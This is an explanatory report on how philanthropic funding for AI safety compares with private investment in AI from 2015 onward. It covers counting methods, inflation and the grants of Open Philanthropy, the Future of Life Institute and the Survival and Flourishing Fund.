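# Philanthropic funding for AI safety compared with private investment in AI, 2015 to 2025

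## How the ratio is defined and measured

Investors put money into artificial intelligence companies in the hope of a return. A much smaller group of donors funds researchers, universities and nonprofits that try to prevent advanced AI from causing severe harm, including human extinction. Writers on AI safety often express the donations as a percentage of the investment. They usually say that this figure was once a few tenths of a percent and became far smaller after 2023, when investment in AI surged. Whether this is right depends largely on which grants one counts, which year one assigns them to, and what one calls investment.

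In this report, AI safety philanthropy means gifts and grants that donors make to reduce severe risks from advanced AI through technical research, policy work or training people. It excludes company budgets and government money.

A few funders account for most of the giving. The largest is Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has made grants since 2019, mainly with money from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, campaigns on AI risk and also makes grants. The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants, many of them to individuals, and gets much of its money from larger funders. The FTX Future Fund made grants for a few months in 2022, until the cryptocurrency exchange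 behind it went bankrupt.

The funding ratio is AI safety philanthropy in a year divided by private investment in AI in the same year:

funding ratio = (AI safety philanthropy ÷ private investment) × 100%

In a hypothetical year when donors give $80 million to AI safety and investors put $100 billion into AI companies, the ratio is 0.08%, or 80 cents of philanthropy for every $1,000 of investment. If donors give $120 million a few years later and investors put in $200 billion, the ratio falls to 0.06% even though giving has risen by half. The ratio can also rise when giving stays flat, if investment falls. A change in the ratio is therefore not, by itself, evidence that donors changed what they did.

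Because grants total far less than investment, omitting a small sum from the grants distorts the ratio far more than omitting it from the investments. In the first example, finding another $10 million of grants would raise the ratio from 0.08% to 0.09%. Investment would have to be overcounted by more than $11 billion to cause the same error.

### Counting the grants

Grant totals come from the funders' own records. Open Philanthropy published a database of its grants, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists its grants on its website. Stephen McAleese added up these grants and updated his count in January 2025 with the data then available for 2024.

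McAleese counts work that aims to reduce risks from advanced AI, especially existential risk, and excludes work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and the labor market. He includes more than laboratory research, citing grants for SERI MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with mentors, and for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which works on policy. Where to draw the line is a matter of judgement, and one reader objected that McAleese had defined AI safety too broadly. That reader argued that the term refers to one branch of research and development, and that activism, policy-making and information security belong to a wider effort that might better be called "AI risk mitigation".

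He had to estimate the AI share for some funders. The Long-Term Future Fund supports work on AI, pandemics and other long-run risks, and he judged that about two-thirds of its grants concerned AI. By that estimate, about $4.3 million of the $6.67 million it granted in 2023 counts toward the total.

His yearly series mainly covers the major funds. It leaves out smaller funds, academic grants, most individual donations and the safety teams inside AI companies, so he calls the result "probably conservative". Some of these omissions are small. He put individual donors at probably at least $1 million a year, and the members of Giving What We Can, who pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity, at about another $1 million.

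McAleese's series excludes a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021. By his count, Open Philanthropy, the leading funder, had given about $336 million to AI safety since its founding, so the excluded gift is nearly twice as large. Leaving it out is defensible, because money given to a grantmaker funds no work until the grantmaker passes it on, and it makes sense to count it then. But anyone who does this has to track the institute's later grants, or the money will never enter the total.

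The same reasoning applies to regranting, in which one funder gives money to another that makes its own grants. A dollar that goes from Open Philanthropy to the Long-Term Future Fund and on to a researcher appears in both funders' records, so adding their totals counts it twice. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the fund's income in 2022 and gave it $3.1 million in 2023. McAleese subtracts those transfers from Open Philanthropy's total and keeps the fund's own grants, so each dollar is counted once, under the last funder to handle it. The dollar is also counted in the year the fund spends it, which may be later than the year Open Philanthropy gave it.

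He describes no such correction for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has also given significant sums to the Long-Term Future Fund. He left out Longview Philanthropy, a smaller funder, partly because much of its money seemed to come from Open Philanthropy. This prevents double counting but also omits whatever Longview's other donors gave. Double counting can also occur between philanthropic and public funding. The US National Science Foundation set aside $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, and $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy.

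Counting the $3.1 million transfer twice would have raised the 2023 total by less than 4%. McAleese's figures for that year are about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, or about $80 million together. Double counting is still worth avoiding, but it could make a rising ratio appear to fall only if the rise was slight.

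### Promises and payments

A more serious problem is which year to count a grant in. A commitment is money a funder has promised, and funders usually record it in full in the year of approval, even if they pay it out over several years. A disbursement is money a funder has paid to a grantee in a given year. Public grant databases mostly record commitments.

Open Philanthropy's grants make the difference large. Its median AI safety grant was about $257,000 by McAleese's count, but its average was $1.67 million, so a few very large grants make up much of the total. Some of these run for years. In 2021 it granted $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. The database records the full $11 million in 2021, whereas even payments would be $2.2 million a year. McAleese attributes the large year-to-year changes in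 Open Philanthropy's totals to such grants.

Suppose investment stays at $100 billion a year and donors make $40 million of one-year grants every year. In year 1, they also approve a $40 million grant, which they pay in five installments of $8 million.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants approved | $80 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Ratio on approvals | 0.080% | 0.040% | 0.040% |
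| Grants paid | $48 million | $48 million | $48 million |
| Ratio on payments | 0.048% | 0.048% | 0.048% |

The ratio halves between year 1 and year 2 if grants are counted when approved, but stays the same if they are counted when paid. Nobody has cut funding, and grantees have the same amount to spend in both years.

McAleese smoothed the totals to reduce this problem. After a reader questioned his weights, he settled on a moving average that gives the current year a weight of 0.4 and the previous year's average a weight of 0.6. If donors had been giving $40 million a year before year 1, the smoothed totals in the example would be $56 million, $49.6 million and about $45.8 million. The false drop from year 1 to year 2 shrinks from 50% to about 11%, but the smoothed figure for year 3 is below what donors actually paid. An exact correction would require each grant's payment schedule.

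Commitments and payments add up to nearly the same sum over a long enough period, so averages over several years are fairly reliable. Single-year figures are not reliable, and those for the most recent years need particular care. When donors are increasing their giving, new commitments exceed payments, so a ratio based on commitments will be higher than one based on what grantees have received.

### What counts as investment

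The investment figures come from the AI Index, a yearly statistical report by the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The AI Index gets them from Quid, a data company, and revises the figures for past years in later editions, so a ratio should be cited with the edition it uses.

Quid starts from more than 8 million company profiles. According to the method notes in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), it uses the commercial database Capital IQ by default and fills gaps with Crunchbase. It then searches company descriptions and websites for the phrases "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning". Quid counts any matching company as an AI company, which includes developers of large language models and might include a maker of accounting software that advertises its use of machine learning. Our World in Data, which republishes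 the figures, warns in its notes to *Private investment in AI by region* (2026) that this method misclassifies some firms.

So the denominator is much broader than the money spent building the most advanced systems. Stanford HAI's *Economy* (2026), the AI Index chapter with the investment data, puts global private investment in AI at $344.7 billion in 2025. Of that, $170.9 billion went to companies working on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Comparing safety grants with generative AI investment alone would make the 2025 ratio about twice as high (arithmetic).

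The AI Index defines private investment as private financing, such as venture capital and private equity, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. This includes debt as well as shares, because Quid defines a private placement as a sale of newly issued securities of either kind to a select group of investors. Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2025) cautions that the $1.5 million threshold is not adjusted for inflation. This hardly affects the total, since companies near the threshold raise very little money. The method notes also give the window for the threshold as 2015 to 2025, while the chapter gives 2013 as the start, but this discrepancy should also have little effect on the total.

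Some deals have no published size. Quid recorded 5,505 private investment events in 2025, and 324 of them had undisclosed amounts. Dividing the year's total by the other 5,181 gives $66.5 million, exactly the average deal size that Stanford HAI reports, so the undisclosed deals apparently add nothing to the total. Including them would probably change little, because most deals of known size were under $50 million, and even at $50 million each the missing ones would add less than 5%. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, fills in a median value for deals of unknown size in the series behind Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence (estimated)* (2025), so a ratio based on its figures is not interchangeable with one based on Quid's.

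The larger gaps in the private investment series are deliberate. The series excludes what companies spend on their own research and development, all public-sector funding, and investment in publicly traded companies, including the large technology firms. Alphabet's pay to its own AI researchers, for example, is not counted. Quid's records do include stakes that corporate venture arms take in other firms, so a listed company's money can enter the total when it goes to a startup.

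The series also excludes capital expenditure, or capex, which is a company's spending on long-lived assets such as data centers, chips and buildings. The biggest spenders are the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers: Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and, in some sources, Oracle. Capex can serve as a separate denominator, but it measures something different from private investment, and adding the two could count the same money twice when a startup uses funds it has raised to pay for a hyperscaler's computers.

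A ratio based only on private investment leaves out substantial public money, so it overstates philanthropy's share of global spending on AI. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government guidance funds, state investment funds with both financial and strategic aims, put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Quid's total for private investment in China covers a different period, 2013 to 2025, and is $131.8 billion.

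The same chapter includes a broader measure, corporate investment, which is private investment plus mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings. Our World in Data's *Global corporate investment in AI* (2026) defines a minority stake as an ownership interest of less than half of a company's shares, and a public offering as a sale of shares or other securities to the general public. Much of the difference between the two measures consists of purchases of existing companies, in which money passes from one owner to another without necessarily paying for new work on AI. This is a good reason to prefer private investment as the standard denominator.

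The choice of denominator affects the ratio's trend as well as its level. In the 2026 edition, private investment rose from $145.4 billion in 2021 to $344.7 billion in 2025, and the corporate total that includes it rose from $360.7 billion to $581.7 billion. Private investment's share of that total grew from about 40% to 59%. If AI safety grants had exactly doubled between those two years, their ratio to private investment would have fallen by about 16%, while their ratio to corporate investment would have risen by about 24%.

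A single large deal can also change a year's ratio. OpenAI raised $40 billion in 2025, almost 12% of that year's private investment (own calculation). If OpenAI had closed the round a few months earlier, in 2024, the ratio would have been lower for 2024 and higher for 2025, even with the same philanthropic funding.

### Inflation

A comparison that covers ten years would seem to call for an inflation adjustment. The ratio does not need one, provided that both sums are in the dollars of the same year. To turn a year's grants G into 2021 dollars, one multiplies them by some factor k, the price level of 2021 divided by the price level of that year. One multiplies the year's investment I by the same k. The factor then cancels:

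(k × G) ÷ (k × I) = G ÷ I

Adjusting only one side of the ratio for inflation distorts it, and this is easy to do by accident. Grant databases record the dollars that funders promised, and the AI Index also reports investment in the dollars of each year. But Our World in Data, whose charts are a convenient source for the investment series, converts the AI Index figures into constant 2021 dollars, as it did with the previous edition in *Global total private investment in AI* (2025). No price index exists for the particular goods and services that AI investment buys, so Our World in Data uses the US Consumer Price Index to show what else the money could have bought at the time. The adjusted series is useful for comparing investment in 2015 with investment in 2025, but not for calculating a ratio with unadjusted grants.

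If prices have risen by 25% since 2021, the $100 billion of investment in the earlier example is $80 billion in 2021 dollars. Dividing the unadjusted $80 million of philanthropic funding by that figure gives 0.1%, but the correct ratio is 0.08%. For years before 2021, the same mistake makes the ratio too small, because converting the investment into 2021 dollars increases it.

US consumer prices rose by roughly 14% between 2015 and 2021 and 16% between 2021 and 2024. A ratio of nominal dollars to constant 2021 dollars would therefore be about 12% too low for 2015 and about 16% too high for 2024. This error would add a false increase of nearly a third between those two years, enough to hide a real fall of about a quarter.

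## 2015 to 2018: the first AI safety grants

The Future of Life Institute made the first large round of AI safety grants in 2015. That January, it held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk then promised $10 million for a research program, and Galef (2015) announced the gift on the institute's behalf in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*.

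About 300 researchers and groups applied for a total of $105 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). The institute chose 37 teams in July. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reported that the awards came to about $7 million and that the institute would keep the remaining $4 million of Musk's money for whichever areas proved most promising.

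Some of the $7 million came from Open Philanthropy, then a project within the charity evaluator GiveWell. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains why Open Philanthropy contributed. Musk's contribution to this round was limited to $6 million, and Open Philanthropy's staff, who had read the applications, thought that good proposals would go unfunded, so they added $1,186,000. Musk had also required the institute to pay out his money over three years at $2 million a year, so it could not have allocated all of it if it had funded any one-year or two-year projects. Open Philanthropy's money allowed the institute to fund shorter projects and still allocate all of Musk's.

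The largest grant was $1.5 million to the philosopher Nick Bostrom for an AI policy research center that Oxford and Cambridge were to run together. The next largest was $342,727 to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, for work on giving AI systems human values. The median grant was $125,000 (own calculation from the institute's list). Thirteen of the 37 grants were for $100,000 or less, and four of those were for at least $98,000. Some applicants probably kept their requests low deliberately, since GiveWell reports that finalists had been told that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance. GiveWell suspected that the pressure to keep budgets small drove away some strong applicants, and that this partly explained why the program funded so little work on deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI.

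The grants covered a broad range of subjects. The projects summarized in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* include efforts to detect when an AI system has met a situation it does not understand, study how people might build superintelligent machines, and infer what humans want from their often irrational choices. Five other grants dealt with autonomous weapons, employment, the economics of automation, threats to the financial system, and legal liability for harm done by robots. A strict definition of AI safety might exclude these five, but they came to about $600,000, or 9% of the total.

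The Future of Life Institute's annual report puts its grant total at $7.1 million, but its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* puts it at $6.5 million. The individual awards in the annual report add up to $6.70 million, which is the safest figure.

A larger uncertainty is how much of the program to count toward 2015. Musk and Open Philanthropy together promised about $11.2 million that year, and the institute awarded $6.7 million. But it paid grantees only about $2.6 million in 2015 (89% of its $2.9 million in total spending), mostly as first installments. The program's 2015 figure is therefore more than four times as large if it counts donors' promises rather than payments to researchers.

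### Open Philanthropy's first grants

The $1,186,000 was Open Philanthropy's contribution to AI safety in 2015, and it is already part of the institute's $6.7 million.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, under Russell. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, called this the largest of Open Philanthropy's grants to the field, which totaled around $7.5 million by that October. Subtracting the 2015 grant leaves about $6.3 million for the first nine months or so of 2016, most of which went to the center.

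Two grants in 2017 were together larger than all earlier grants combined. Open Philanthropy promised $30 million to OpenAI in March. In October it promised $3.75 million over three years to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of aligning advanced AI with human interests (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*). The two grants total $33.75 million, more than five times the 2016 figure, and 89% of that was for OpenAI. The full 2017 total may be higher, because this figure leaves out any smaller grants.

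If Open Philanthropy paid both grants in equal yearly installments, it paid $11.25 million in 2018. This amount is harder to compare with its new commitments that year. *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* (Karnofsky, 2019) reports "well over $100 million" in recommended grants, but that total covers all of Open Philanthropy's causes, from AI to scientific research.

Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Life Institute $100,000 in 2017 and $250,000 in 2018 for general support, and filed both grants under global catastrophic risks rather than AI. A search of the AI category alone would miss them, though they are too small to matter much here.

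### An estimate of the whole field

Farquhar (2017) wrote *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* for the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving. He added up the budgets of organizations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. Grants show what a few funders promised, but he tried to count money when researchers spent it rather than when a donor announced it.

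| Year | Estimated spending | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | +87% |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | +100% |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million | +60% |

In 2014, nearly all philanthropic funding for AI safety went to two groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. By 2016, more than 50 organizations had some AI safety program, many of them thanks to grants from the Future of Life Institute.

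Farquhar assumed that the teams spent none of those grants in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later, because universities take months to process a grant. This schedule is probably a little late. Open Philanthropy (2017) reported in April 2017 that the projects had been running for a year and a half, so some work began in the autumn of 2015. Moving a tenth of the awards back to 2015 would raise that year's estimate by about $0.7 million, or a fifth.

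The estimate also includes safety researchers at companies, whom this report's definition of philanthropy excludes. Farquhar thought that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had the equivalent of three to four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, and that OpenAI and Google Brain had between 0.5 and 1.5 each. He assumed a cost of $300,000 per researcher, so the three teams would cost $1.2 million to $2.1 million a year. Removing them would lower the 2017 forecast to between $8.4 million and $9.3 million.

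Farquhar's chart gives a total of $10.5 million for 2017, including his guess of $1 million for the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. Without that guess, the total is $9.5 million, close to the figure of about $9 million that people often quote, though the quoted figure may have a different origin. He called the 2017 data "a very loose guess", and some of the growth before then reflects higher pay more than additional work. By his estimate, a researcher who left a poorly funded nonprofit for OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much. About $9 million is a reasonable figure for 2017, but it could easily be off by a million or two in either direction.

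### Whether the OpenAI grant counts

Farquhar published his estimate a month before Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI. The grant was nearly three times what he expected the whole field to spend that year, so the ratio for 2017 depends mainly on how one counts the grant.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its backers announced pledges of $1 billion. Most of that money never arrived. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, who would include Open Philanthropy. The full pledge would equal almost 4% of all corporate investment in AI in 2015, so counting pledges rather than money received can greatly overstate philanthropic funding relative to investment.

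The donations that did arrive are hard to classify. The donor's purpose is a better test of whether a gift was for AI safety than the grantee's mission. OpenAI's stated mission was to build safe AI and spread its benefits widely, so a definition based on mission would count every gift to it as safety funding. It would also count a good deal of ordinary AI research, because most companies developing AI say that they want it to be safe. Only Open Philanthropy explained its purpose in enough detail for the better test to be applied.

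Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) describes a grant of $10 million a year for three years, made under its program on risks from advanced AI. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the work its money would pay for. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI was likely to matter far more than organizations that worked only on reducing risk. It also reasoned that a funder with a close relationship to OpenAI could influence how it behaved.

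The grant was therefore intended as AI safety philanthropy, but most of it probably went to other work. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art in AI. OpenAI had originally approached it about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy offered general support instead, which OpenAI could spend on anything. Under Farquhar's assumptions, OpenAI was spending at most $450,000 a year on safety researchers at the end of 2016, less than a twentieth of what Open Philanthropy was about to give it each year. OpenAI may have used the grant to expand its safety team, but the team would have had to grow more than twentyfold for all the money to go to safety.

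The definition used here is based on what a gift is meant to do, so the grant belongs in the total. It should be spread over its three years because Open Philanthropy set the yearly amounts in advance. But anyone using the ratio to judge how much safety research donors paid for should leave the grant out.

### The ratios

This section's figures for private investment in AI come from the chart of corporate investment in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Private investment was $25.72 billion in 2017 and $43.1 billion in 2018. The 2017 figure could be misread as $37.32 billion because the two labels are close together on the chart. But corporate investment that year was $53.72 billion, including $24.68 billion in mergers and acquisitions, which leaves only $29.04 billion for everything else.

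For 2015 and 2016, the chart gives corporate totals of $25.43 billion and $33.82 billion but doesn't label private investment. Private investment made up 48% of the corporate total in 2017 and 54% in 2018. If its share was similar in the two earlier years, it was about $12 billion to $14 billion in 2015 and $16 billion to $18 billion in 2016. Figures from an edition of the AI Index that labels private investment for those years should replace these rough estimates.

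The table below shows the resulting ratios, which were calculated for this report. It uses Farquhar's estimates for 2015 and 2016, which include company teams, and $9 million for 2017. He made no estimate for 2018, so the 2018 ratio is based on the assumption that spending outside OpenAI stayed at $9 million.

| Year | Private investment | Spending outside the OpenAI grant | Ratio without the grant | Ratio with $10 million a year | Ratio with all $30 million in 2017 |
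|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $12–14 billion (estimate) | $3.3 million | 0.02–0.03% | 0.02–0.03% | 0.02–0.03% |
| 2016 | $16–18 billion (estimate) | $6.6 million | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 2017 | $25.7 billion | $9 million | 0.035% | 0.074% | 0.152% |
| 2018 | $43.1 billion | $9 million (assumed) | 0.021% | 0.044% | 0.021% |

The ratio rose between 2015 and 2016 because spending on safety doubled while investment grew by about a third. The 2017 figure excludes company teams, which the 2016 figure includes, so the slight dip in 2017 in the column without the grant is not evidence of a fall. With Farquhar's full $10.5 million, the 2017 ratio would be 0.041%, about the same as in 2016.

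Counting grants when they were awarded, rather than when the money was spent, gives a higher figure for 2015. The Future of Life Institute's $6.7 million alone was about 0.05% of private investment, roughly twice the ratio based on spending. However, the spending estimates for 2016 and 2017 already include much of this money, so combining them with the 2015 award figure would count that portion twice.

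The 2018 row is the least reliable. Farquhar warned of a possible "funding cliff" in 2018, when several academic grants were due to end, but the field had also been growing quickly. If spending outside OpenAI had doubled to $18 million, the ratio would have been 0.042% without the OpenAI grant and 0.065% with the grant's second installment, when the grant is spread over three years. The ratio with the installment would still have been lower than in 2017, because investment grew by 68%.

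Counting the whole grant in 2017 makes the ratio fall much more sharply, by 86% in a single year, but the field's income did not fall by nearly that much. OpenAI was due the same $10 million in 2018 as in 2017, and the table is based on the assumption that no other funding was cut.

All of these ratios are below 0.2%. To reach 0.3% in 2018, donors would have had to give $129 million to AI safety, comparable to what Open Philanthropy recommended for all of its causes that year.

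People may remember a higher ratio because it was based on a narrower measure of investment. AI Impacts, a research project that also republished Farquhar's estimate, cited provisional data showing about $5 billion in equity deals with AI startups in 2016, growing by around 50% a year. Farquhar's $6.56 million is 0.13% of that $5 billion. If the startup figure grew to $7.5 billion in 2017, $9 million of safety spending would be 0.12% of it, or 0.52% with the whole OpenAI grant added. So "a few tenths of a percent" was a defensible description at the time, on this measure and with that grant included. But it cannot be compared with later ratios based on the AI Index, whose private investment figure for 2016 was probably more than three times as large. Switching from the startup figure to the AI Index figure would make the ratio appear to fall by about 70% even if neither giving nor investment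 had changed.

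## 2019 to 2021: large grants, cryptocurrency gifts and an investment boom

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy approved $55 million for a new think tank at Georgetown University, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). This was nearly twice as large as its grant to OpenAI and roughly a quarter of the more than $200 million that Open Philanthropy recommended for all its causes that year.

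CSET advises the US government on the security implications of new technologies, starting with AI. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the grant was to last five years and was large partly because a new center needs a long commitment to get started.

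Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million that August. The August grant was for three years, according to *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*, a page from Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. With its earlier grant, the three grants total $101.9 million. This is roughly consistent with CSET's announcement that its main funder had added $42 million, bringing its total funds for 2019 to 2025 to more than $100 million. The $42 million is about $3 million more than Open Philanthropy recorded for August.

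The table below lists these grants and some of Open Philanthropy's other AI grants from the same years. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* covers the fellowship, which supports doctoral students, and its grants database lists the 2019 grant to MIRI. The details of two university grants come from Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* and *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)*, which reproduce Open Philanthropy's descriptions.

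| Year | Recipient | Amount | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | CSET | $55 million | 5 years |
| 2019 | MIRI | $2.65 million | |
| 2019 | AI Fellowship | $2.33 million | |
| 2019 | UC Berkeley (Jacob Steinhardt) | $1.11 million | 3 years |
| 2020 | AI Fellowship | $2.3 million | |
| 2021 | CSET (January) | $8 million | |
| 2021 | CSET (August) | $38.92 million | 3 years |
| 2021 | Center for Human-Compatible AI | $11 million | 5 years |
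| 2021 | Stanford University (Percy Liang) | $1.5 million | 3 years |
| 2021 | AI Fellowship | $1 million | |

These grants add up to $61.1 million in 2019, $2.3 million in 2020 and $60.4 million in 2021. All three sums are minimums, and the one for 2020 is much too low. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists 14 grants from 2020 that went almost entirely to work on AI governance, the rules and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. It lists only one from 2019, the $55 million for CSET. Despite making more governance grants in 2020, Open Philanthropy probably committed much less money to them than in 2019. It said its spending in this area varied with how much time its staff had and which opportunities they found.

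A trend line fitted to Open Philanthropy's yearly totals gives an idea of how much is missing. In *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, Grilo (2022) converted the totals for 2015 to 2021 into 2020 dollars, found that they rose by an average of $9.3 million a year, and extended the line to predict $105 million for 2025. Removing the inflation he assumed lowers that prediction to about $96 million, and following the line back to 2018, the middle of his period, gives about $31 million. Because a fitted line of this kind passes through the average of its data, Open Philanthropy must have granted an average of about $31 million a year, or $216 million over the seven years (this report's calculation).

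The grants listed above and those identified for 2015 to 2017 account for about $165 million of this in 2020 dollars. That leaves about $50 million for all of 2018, most of 2020 and the smaller grants in the other years. The 2020 total was at most about $53 million, and probably far lower.

The yearly totals varied greatly. Their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically lie from their average, was also about $31 million (calculated from Grilo's results). CSET alone received almost half of the $216 million, so the ratios for these years depend heavily on whether one counts its grants and in which years.

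### Spreading the CSET grant over five years

Counting only a fifth of the $55 million in 2019 lowers the total for that year's listed grants from $61.1 million to $17.1 million. Private investment that year was $58.18 billion, so the grants equal 0.029% of it instead of 0.105% (calculated from these figures).

The lower figure is too low because grants from earlier years were still paying out. In 2019, OpenAI received $10 million from Open Philanthropy's 2017 grants, and MIRI received $1.25 million if Open Philanthropy paid it in equal installments. Adding these sums and spreading the Berkeley grant over its three years gives $27.6 million, or 0.047% of private investment, which is less than half the ratio based on approvals.

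The same method raises the 2020 total from $2.3 million to $13.7 million, because CSET still had $11 million to spend that year. It lowers the 2021 total from $60.4 million to $36 million. These figures assume that each grant's first installment came in the year of approval, and they count grants without a known term in full.

### Whether a policy center counts

The CSET grant funded policy work, but it counts as AI safety philanthropy because of the donor's purpose. Open Philanthropy thought national security officials were too focused on technological superiority, which does not by itself prevent accidents or arms races. It hoped better advice would make governments take these dangers seriously. In its list of governance grants, it estimated that more than 90% of the money for CSET supported work on AI governance.

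The main objection is that much of CSET's work would not look like AI safety to most readers. CSET describes its subject as the connection between emerging technology and security policy, and by late 2021 it had produced more than 120 reports on it. Probably few of its readers in government were thinking about human extinction. Open Philanthropy says it funds governance work that could improve the outcome of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, whether or not the people doing the work are concerned about extinction.

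Open Philanthropy was also unsure whether the grant would help. It worried that CSET might draw attention to AI too early and lead to harmful regulation. It has since said that this kind of uncertainty is more common in its governance grants than in its technical ones, and has illustrated the effect with a hypothetical $1 million grant. If the grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, its expected benefit is 40 units. Adding a 20% chance of 100 units of harm reduces that to 20.

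This matters when the ratio is used to measure how much safety the funding produces. The CSET grants still belong in a count of what donors gave, because technical research can also fail and the ratio is not adjusted for that either. But because the grants are so large, it is worth checking any trend with and without them.

### Two estimates from the time

The career advice charity 80,000 Hours estimated that donors in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to find the most effective ways to do good, spent $40 million on reducing risks from AI in 2019. According to its *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), this was about 10% of the movement's funding, compared with 44% for global health.

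Most of the $40 million is an average of Open Philanthropy's grants from 2017 to 2019. The rest is a share of what other donors gave to improving the long-term future and building up the movement, which is a rough guess of $30 million a year. Two Open Philanthropy grants, $30 million for OpenAI and $55 million for CSET, account for most of the total, as together they would add about $28 million a year to a three-year average.

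A three-year average suits OpenAI's three-year grant, but it assigns $18.3 million a year to CSET, whose five-year grant came to $11 million a year. Correcting this lowers the estimate to about $33 million, and its share of private investment from 0.069% to 0.056%. The corrected figure is somewhat higher than the $27.6 million calculated above from listed grants, as expected, because it also covers other donors and smaller grants. 80,000 Hours called its figures "extremely rough", but the two methods give fairly similar results.

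In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. That was between 0.014% and 0.068% of the $73.79 billion of private investment in AI that year. Ord's range includes both versions of the 2019 estimate from 80,000 Hours, so it is too wide to show whether funding rose or fell between the two years.

Leaders of the movement surveyed at a meeting in 2020 thought that 28% of its money and labor should ideally go to AI, while 80,000 Hours guessed that 13% did. 80,000 Hours suggested that areas such as AI were still building capacity and working out what to support. If so, a lack of projects that donors wanted to fund may have limited giving more than a lack of money did.

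### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn had been making many of his donations through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports research on threats to humanity. Andrew Critch had been closely involved in making Tallinn's grants to organizations, and he managed the transition when BERI stopped handling them, according to *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund took over some of this work. It started in 2019 with about $2 million that BERI passed on from Tallinn.

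The fund, which calls itself a "virtual fund", organizes and evaluates applications, but Tallinn and other donors usually make the grants. Its yearly totals therefore consist mostly of recommended grants, some of which may never be made.

Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka designed the procedure for choosing grants and named it the S-process, short for "simulation process". According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the funders of each round agree on six recommenders, who read the applications. Each recommender estimates how valuable an additional dollar would be to each applicant at different levels of funding. For example, the first $100,000 might pay for a small group's only researcher, while the fifth might add little. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their estimates during the round.

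The funders similarly estimate how much they value letting each recommender direct another dollar. Software then uses both sets of estimates to simulate many ways of dividing the money. In the round described in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), the funders could also adjust the final amounts and make grants that the process had not endorsed.

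The procedure favors projects that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone finds acceptable. For example, a funder might trust two recommenders equally and have $1 million to give. If one strongly favors charity X and sees no value in Y, the other holds the opposite view, and both think charity Z is fairly good, averaging their scores could send all the money to Z. If each recommender directs half of the money instead, X and Y receive $500,000 each and Z gets nothing.

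The Survival and Flourishing Fund grew quickly. Its first round under this system had six recommenders and two funders, Tallinn and the fund itself, according to the *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019). The organizers planned to give away $1 million to $2 million. A copy of the fund's home page on Longterm Wiki gives totals of $2 million for 2019, $5 million for 2020 and $20 million for 2021.

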